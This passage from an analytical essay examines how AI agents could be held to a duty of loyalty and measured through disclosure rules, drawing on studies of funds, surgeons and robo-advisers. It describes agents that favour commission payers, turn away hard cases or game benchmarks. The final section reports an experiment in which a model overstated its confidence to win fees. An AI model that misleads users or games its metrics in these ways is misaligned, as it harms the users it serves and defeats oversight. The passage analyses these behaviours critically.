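- It uses data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- It gets her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty is attractive when there is no benchmark because some breaches are clear without any measure of harm. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets has broken his duty even if the client loses nothing, and the same would be true of a provider that sells a shopper's purchase history. The duty also applies to the company, which knows what it earns from each choice, and doesn't depend on the user discovering anything.

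The proposal covers only what a user has delegated, and would begin with health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. American courts have extended such duties before. Many mortgage brokers earned more by selling loans with higher interest rates, and after the crisis that began in 2007, more courts held that brokers owed their customers a duty of loyalty.

New legislation would probably be necessary, because traditional agency law requires the person who delegates to control what the agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would find enough control in the relationship between a user and a software company. The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, which is still a discussion draft. It would have providers register with the FTC and would prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider to the user's detriment. The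 registry would cover privacy and security standards, not performance.

### Proving that an agent was disloyal

Even under a duty of loyalty, somebody still has to assess agents to prove that a company broke the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that users can't see when an agent steers them to a partner's product, and that each user typically loses too little to justify a lawsuit. They conclude that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough.

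Evidence of a slight bias exists only across many users. Suppose an agent often chooses between two hotels of equal quality and price, and only one pays the provider a commission. A neutral agent would pick that hotel half the time, but this agent picks it 54 percent of the time. A user with ten such bookings would expect 5.4 at the paying hotel instead of 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 bookings, the paying hotel would get about 5,400 instead of 5,000. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, because the standard deviation is only 50. A regulator would need the pooled records of choices and commissions to make this calculation, and only the provider has them.

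Genasci Smith and colleagues also want providers to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. This should work well for an agent that deletes someone's emails, but it is less suited to one that slightly favours certain hotels, because no single booking looks like an incident and the provider may not have checked for a pattern.

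To test whether commissions influence the agent, a regulator could require the provider to hide all information about them from the agent in a random tenth of searches. If the hotels that pay commissions got less business in those searches than in the rest, the commissions would be influencing the agent. The test would miss a bias that the provider had trained into the model, since hiding the commissions wouldn't remove it.

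Banning commissions altogether would be easier still to enforce, because an auditor could find the payments in the company's accounts. Consumer Reports' loyalty principle goes part of the way, barring payments that would lead a product to favour one company over equally suitable alternatives. But without commissions, the company behind an agent would need other income, probably from a fee that some users wouldn't pay.

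An agent can also be loyal but unskilled. The agent that missed the £560 insurance quote may have had no conflict of interest. A duty of care might cover its poor search, and American courts already expect reasonable care and skill from insurance brokers. But to decide whether a search was reasonable, a court must ask what a competent agent would have found, so it would still need a benchmark.

American workplace pensions are an example of a duty of loyalty without standard performance figures. The 1974 law on employee benefits, which Genasci Smith and colleagues use as a model for limiting the duty to the tasks a company performs, also requires employers with 401(k) plans to act in their workers' interest. Yet only one of the employers GAO interviewed had considered investment performance when choosing a managed account provider. The employers may all have been loyal, but without standard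 figures they had no good way to find out which provider served their workers best.

The wording of Warner's draft raises the same difficulty. If an agent books a £120 hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, the user has suffered a detriment only if a better option was available to her. To decide that, a court would need to know what else the agent could have booked that day, so the provider would have to keep a record of the rejected hotels as well as the receipt.

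## What disclosure changes and how providers adapt

If a law required every provider to publish a score for its agent, users would benefit only by using the score well, and providers would look for ways to raise it without serving anyone better. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use such scores. In the study, 330 online participants faced a series of decisions that they could make themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some good and some very bad.

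### Ten AI systems and two scores

Each participant made ten decisions about whether a photographed patch of skin was cancerous, ten about whether a loan application should succeed, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence. The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, were right 15 percent of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and then saw ten new systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

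Every system had an accuracy score, which represented its results in outside tests, and a data-quality score, which represented how well its training data had prepared it for new cases. Good systems scored high on both. All lemons had poor data quality, but a third of them had a high accuracy score, much as an agent might do well on a capability test but serve its users badly.

Lemons made up three, six or nine of the ten systems. At each level, one group of 50 people saw no scores and another group of 50 saw the accuracy scores. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both scores.

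Erlei and colleagues compared these people with a rational chooser, who delegates whenever the best system she can identify is more likely to be right than she is. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55 percent of these decisions right alone. With six lemons, two of them have high accuracy scores and look exactly like the four good systems. A system picked from these six is right this often:

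(4 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.15) ÷ 6 = 65 percent

The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

| Lemons among the ten | No scores | Accuracy score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | not tested |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90.0% |

Someone who is right 55 percent of the time should always delegate where the figure is higher and never where it is lower. (The published table of expected payoffs differs slightly from these figures but leads to the same advice in every condition.)

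People adjusted much less than that. The groups with no scores and with accuracy scores, taken together, delegated 60 percent of decisions when there were three lemons, 48 percent with six and 33 percent with nine. Those who saw no scores overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected these errors.

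Seeing the accuracy scores made no significant difference to how often people delegated, but it helped them choose a better system when they did. They earned 36.4 more coins per ten decisions when three of the systems were lemons and 23.8 more when six were, or about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance. In that condition, three of the four systems with high accuracy scores were lemons, so the scores couldn't help much.

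People who saw both scores could identify the one good system with certainty. They earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw neither score, yet they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions. Over the whole session, they earned an average of 147 fewer coins than they would have by always delegating, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. Some may also have preferred to do the puzzles themselves, since 147 coins were worth only about 50 pence. This group was also small, and it faced nine lemons in every set of ten, which may have made its members wary of the good system too. The experiment can't show whether people with full information would delegate more in a better market.

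The experiment favored disclosure in other ways. The difference between the good and bad systems was huge, since the bad ones were right only 15 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, much worse than a coin toss. Real agents may differ by only a few percentage points. The scores also appeared next to the decision, everyone knew how often a high accuracy score was misleading, and no seller could improve its score.

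### Fees on a single page

Index funds are a useful test of disclosure because the best choice is unusually clear. Funds that track the same index earn almost the same return before fees, so an investor who wants nothing else from the company should buy the cheapest one. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) had 730 people divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds that tracked the S&P 500. The participants were 391 Harvard staff members, 252 mostly MBA students at Wharton and 87 mostly college students. Their pay depended on how their chosen funds performed, but only one of the students, drawn at random, received it.

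Everyone got the funds' prospectuses. Some people also got a single page listing each fund's fees in dollars, and others got a page listing each fund's past return, usually since its launch. Those returns were useless for comparing the funds, because the funds had launched on different dates, when the index stood at different levels. Choi and colleagues had also picked a set of funds in which those with higher past returns tended to charge higher fees.

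| Average fee on $10,000 | Staff | MBA students | College students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fund | $255 | $309 | $309 |
| Choosing at random | $431 | $443 | $443 |
| Prospectuses only | $456 | $421 | $431 |
| Prospectuses and fee page | $432 | $366 | $410 |
| Prospectuses and past returns | $450 | $440 | $486 |

The fee page cut the avoidable cost by about half for the MBA students ($55 of $112) but by only an eighth for the staff ($24 of $201). The drop for college students could be due to chance. Even with the fee page, 81 percent of the MBA students and 90 percent of the others did not choose the cheapest portfolio.

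Those last percentages overstate people's mistakes, because the students' second-cheapest fund cost only $11 more than the cheapest. A better measure is the share of money that went into the two expensive funds. Among people with the fee page, that share was 20 percent for the MBA students, 37 percent for the college students and 49 percent for the staff. These are still large mistakes for well-educated people who had a simple comparison on one sheet of paper.

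The page of past returns raised the fees that college students paid by $55 on average. It also moved MBA students towards funds with higher past returns, though the rise in their fees was not statistically significant. The staff didn't respond to it, perhaps because they had already found the returns in the prospectuses. A summary published under the same title (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2005) reports similar results from a second experiment with actively managed funds.

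Each return on that page was accurate, but a comparison site for AI agents could mislead users in the same way by listing each trading agent's return since launch. An agent launched just before a rise in share prices would look better than an identical one launched just after it. People who paid higher fees also felt less confident about their choice and more likely to change it on professional advice, so a plain recommendation might have helped them more than another page of figures.

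### Removing last month's return

A regulator can also change behaviour by stopping providers from displaying a number. Until 2010, Israeli retirement funds prominently displayed their return for the past month. The regulator then banned them from displaying returns for any period shorter than 12 months. Savers could still work out the monthly figure, though few are likely to do so. If a fund had returned 8 percent over the past 13 months and 6 percent over the first 12 of them, its return in the latest month was 1.08 ÷ 1.06 − 1, or 1.9 percent.

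*The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compared money flowing into and out of these funds with flows for Israeli mutual funds, which had a different regulator and could still show monthly returns. The two kinds of fund had followed similar trends before the ban. After it, trading in the retirement funds fell by 30 percent relative to the mutual funds, and savers almost stopped moving money in response to the latest month's return.

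Savers also put more money into riskier funds. One likely reason is that losses are less frequent over longer periods. A portfolio that gains 8 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percent, loses money in about 44 percent of months but only 31 percent of years. People who dislike seeing losses will find the same portfolio easier to hold if they see its returns once a year rather than every month.

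The study's design is strong for a real market because only the display changed, while savers could still find the same information. The comparison isn't perfect, because money in retirement funds is harder to withdraw and is taxed differently. Shaton doesn't claim that savers chose badly before the ban or well after it. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that the shift could raise the savings of an average 30-year-old household by 10 to 20 percent by retirement, but this gain would be compensation for taking more risk and might not happen.

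Robinhood does the opposite, showing customers a running profit-and-loss figure for its trading agents. A customer who watches that figure will see many losses even if the agent is good, and may stop using the agent after a bad week. She still needs to learn quickly if the agent breaks her instructions. A sensible rule might therefore require immediate notice of what an agent did but only yearly figures on how well it performed. The drawback is that a customer with a bad agent would take longer to find out.

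### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons for heart bypass surgery. Patients could use these report cards to avoid bad surgeons, but surgeons could also lower their death rates by refusing the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1 percent risk of death and 20 with a 10 percent risk. He can expect 2.8 deaths in those 100 operations. If he turns away half of the high-risk patients, he can expect 1.8 deaths in 90 operations. His death rate falls by more than a quarter, from 2.8 to 2.0 percent, without any improvement in his skill.

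The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but only as far as the records showed. A surgeon who examines two patients with identical records may see that one is much frailer. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. After the report cards, surgeons in the two states performed bypass surgery on healthier patients than before, relative to surgeons in other states, which suggests that they were avoiding sicker ones.

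The study also followed all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. This group includes patients whom surgeons chose not to operate on, so it shows the effect of report cards on everyone who might have needed surgery. Patients were better matched to hospitals after the report cards appeared, but on balance treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, especially for sicker patients. These were early effects, and report cards may have done more good once hospitals had time to improve.

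An AI agent could pick its clients without anyone noticing. If its provider has to publish the average saving on home insurance, the agent might tell people with a recent flood claim that it can't find them a quote. These are the people who most need help with the search. The best countermeasure is to count everyone who asked, as Dranove and colleagues did in their research. A refused request would enter the average as a saving of zero.

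This would sometimes punish good conduct. An agent that is bad at finding flood cover should say so, but a rule that counts every refusal as a failure would encourage it to try anyway. Adjusting the results for the difficulty of each case would reduce that problem, but the provider would have to hand over details such as claims histories and could exaggerate how difficult its cases were.

### The best 4 percent of accounts

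In 2016 and 2017, Hedgeable, an American automated adviser, published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Hedgeable had included fewer than 4 percent of its client accounts, and these had done better than average. It had also based the competitors' returns on approximations rather than on how they actually invested. The company paid an $80,000 penalty in 2018 without admitting or denying the findings.

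Selecting accounts in this way can make returns look much higher through luck alone. If clients' returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best 4 percent of accounts will average almost 11 points more than all accounts together. Hedgeable may not have picked its best accounts, but its selection could still have substantially inflated the returns it reported.

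A provider of AI agents can do something similar without leaving out any customers. It can run 20 versions of a trading agent for a year, then shut down all but the best and advertise that one. If none of the versions has any skill and the spread of returns is the same, the best of the 20 will on average finish about 9 points ahead of the group.

To prevent this, a rule could make providers register each version before it starts trading and report every account, including closed ones. An outsider would then have to check the list against the broker's records. That audit would take a larger share of revenue at small firms. A firm the size of Hedgeable, which managed about $81 million, would earn about $400,000 a year if it charged 0.5 percent, and a $20,000 audit would take a twentieth of that. Even with every account reported, the average would mix cautious clients with adventurous ones,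 so a user would still need separate figures for people who take about as much risk as she does.

### Passing a test by staying close to the index

Australia's pension test allows an average shortfall of half a percentage point a year. A manager can pass it by investing well, but the safest way is to hold almost exactly what the indexes hold.

Take four managers who charge average fees and have a full ten-year record:

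| Manager | True yearly edge over the benchmark | Typical yearly gap from luck | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the indexes | 0 | 0.3 points | almost zero |
| Departs a little | 0 | 1 point | 6% |
| Departs a lot | 0 | 3 points | 30% |
| Departs a lot, with skill | 0.3 points | 3 points | 20% |

The skilled manager in the last row would earn members more over a career than the one who copies the indexes, but is far more likely to fail. A second failure in a row is also quite likely, because consecutive ten-year records share nine years. After that second failure, the product can't accept new members.

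In the Australian Treasury's 2022 review of the test, funds said they respond to this incentive by staying closer to the benchmark and avoiding investments that the indexes represent badly. Funds would prefer an easier test, so what they say is weaker evidence than their holdings would be. Staying close to an index isn't always bad for members, since it is cheap and most managers who depart from the index don't have the skill in the last row.

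After the review, the government lengthened the averaging period from eight years to ten, which makes a fund less likely to fail through bad luck but slows the response to real decline. A fund that had matched its benchmark for years and then began trailing it by 1 point a year would fail in the fifth year of decline under an eight-year average and in the sixth under a ten-year one.

Shopping agents could stay close to a benchmark too. If a regulator compares the price an agent paid with the lowest price at five named shops, the provider has a good reason to search only those five. Its agent would always match the benchmark but would miss any cheaper shop outside it. The regulator could instead pick the shops at random and reveal them only afterwards, but then a provider couldn't check its own score in advance, and a monthly change in the score might come from the choice of shops.

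### Savings from a price nobody pays

An agent looks better if its provider measures savings against a price that few people pay, such as a car's list price. A published measure can also change which deal the agent accepts. Suppose providers of car-buying agents must report how far they bring the price down from the dealer's first offer. One dealer opens at $32,000 and will settle for $30,000. Another asks $29,500 and won't go lower. An agent that maximizes this measure will choose the first dealer and report a saving of $2,000, and its user will pay $500 more than she needed to.

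European Union law already limits how ordinary shops can exaggerate discounts. A shop that announces a discount must generally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, so it can't raise a price on Thursday and advertise the old price as a discount on Friday. The same rule would work for AI agents that buy goods at posted prices. It would help little with cars or internet contracts, where people don't pay the posted price.

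For negotiated prices, the baseline would have to be what similar customers had recently paid. Somebody would have to collect those prices, adjust them for differences between the deals and protect the customers' privacy. Sellers would also see the average and might refuse to go below it. The result would compare the user with other buyers rather than measure the user's own saving.

### Agents that overstate their confidence

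A user might not need published scores if her agent told her honestly, before each task, how likely it was to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when the agent earns a fee only if she delegates the task.

In their model, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself with certain success, at an effort that costs her 0.5. Or she can pay the agent 0.1, which it keeps whether it succeeds or fails. Delegating is therefore worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent:

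chance of success − 0.1 > 1 − 0.5

Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85 percent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 percent chance. Only the agent knows which. It reports high or low confidence, and the user decides. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest, or how often it meets easy tasks. She finds out whether it could do a task only if she delegates it. (These are the numbers from the paper's experiment; the theory is more general.)

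Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't last in the two-round game, even though the agent has a reputation to protect in the first round. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't reduce her trust.

How much an agent exaggerates its confidence depends on its reputation. If users would trust it even after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If one failure would lose it the next fee, it faces an 85 percent chance of that loss, so it always exaggerates when the current fee is worth more to it than 85 percent of the next one, and otherwise only some of the time. In the theory, agents may also hide their confidence on easy tasks, but only if users think fewer than half of agents are honest.

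Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, play the agent 4,000 times. The prompt gave the true chance of success and told the model to act as a strategic agent and maximise its own payoff. The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones, though other wordings of the prompt raised the figure for hard tasks to as much as 86 percent. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

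The damage is easy to work out for a strategic agent that meets equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. A high report comes from an easy task 0.5 × 0.98 = 49 percent of the time and from a hard one 0.5 × 0.56 = 28 percent. Among high reports, the chance of success is:

(0.49 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15) ÷ (0.49 + 0.28) ≈ 60 percent

It would be 85 percent with an honest agent. At 60 percent, the user does no better by delegating than by doing the task herself, so she now gains nothing from an agent that could have helped her with half of her tasks.

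Across all the situations in the experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the agent exaggerates would recover less than a third of that loss, because she could discount high reports but still couldn't tell which of them came from hard tasks.

The model also exaggerated its own ability. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once normally and once as a player in the game. Its average confidence exceeded its share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points normally and by 19 points in the game. When it claimed at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent inside it.

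This is weak evidence about how today's commercial agents behave, because the experiment used one model and simulated users, and the prompt practically invited the model to mislead them. It is better evidence that a model can exaggerate profitably when its instructions reward it for doing so. Arghal and colleagues also warn that training a model to please users can produce similar behaviour without such an instruction.

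Charging only for success would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. On a hard task, an agent that exaggerates would still have a 15 percent chance of earning the fee, compared with nothing if the user does the task herself. To remove the incentive, the agent would also have to pay a penalty for failure. With a fee of 0.10 for success and a penalty of 0.02 for failure, an agent that exaggerates on a hard task would expect to lose 0.002 (0.15 × 0.10 − 0.85 × 0.02 = −0.002). It would still expect to earn 0.082 on an easy task, so a small penalty would be enough to deter exaggeration in a single round.

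Such a contract needs someone to decide whether the agent succeeded. That is easy for a train booking or software that either runs or doesn't. For a negotiated price or an insurance policy, the agent could collect its fee for a poor result that looked like a success. The penalty would also give a provider another reason to turn away difficult customers, as the surgeons did.
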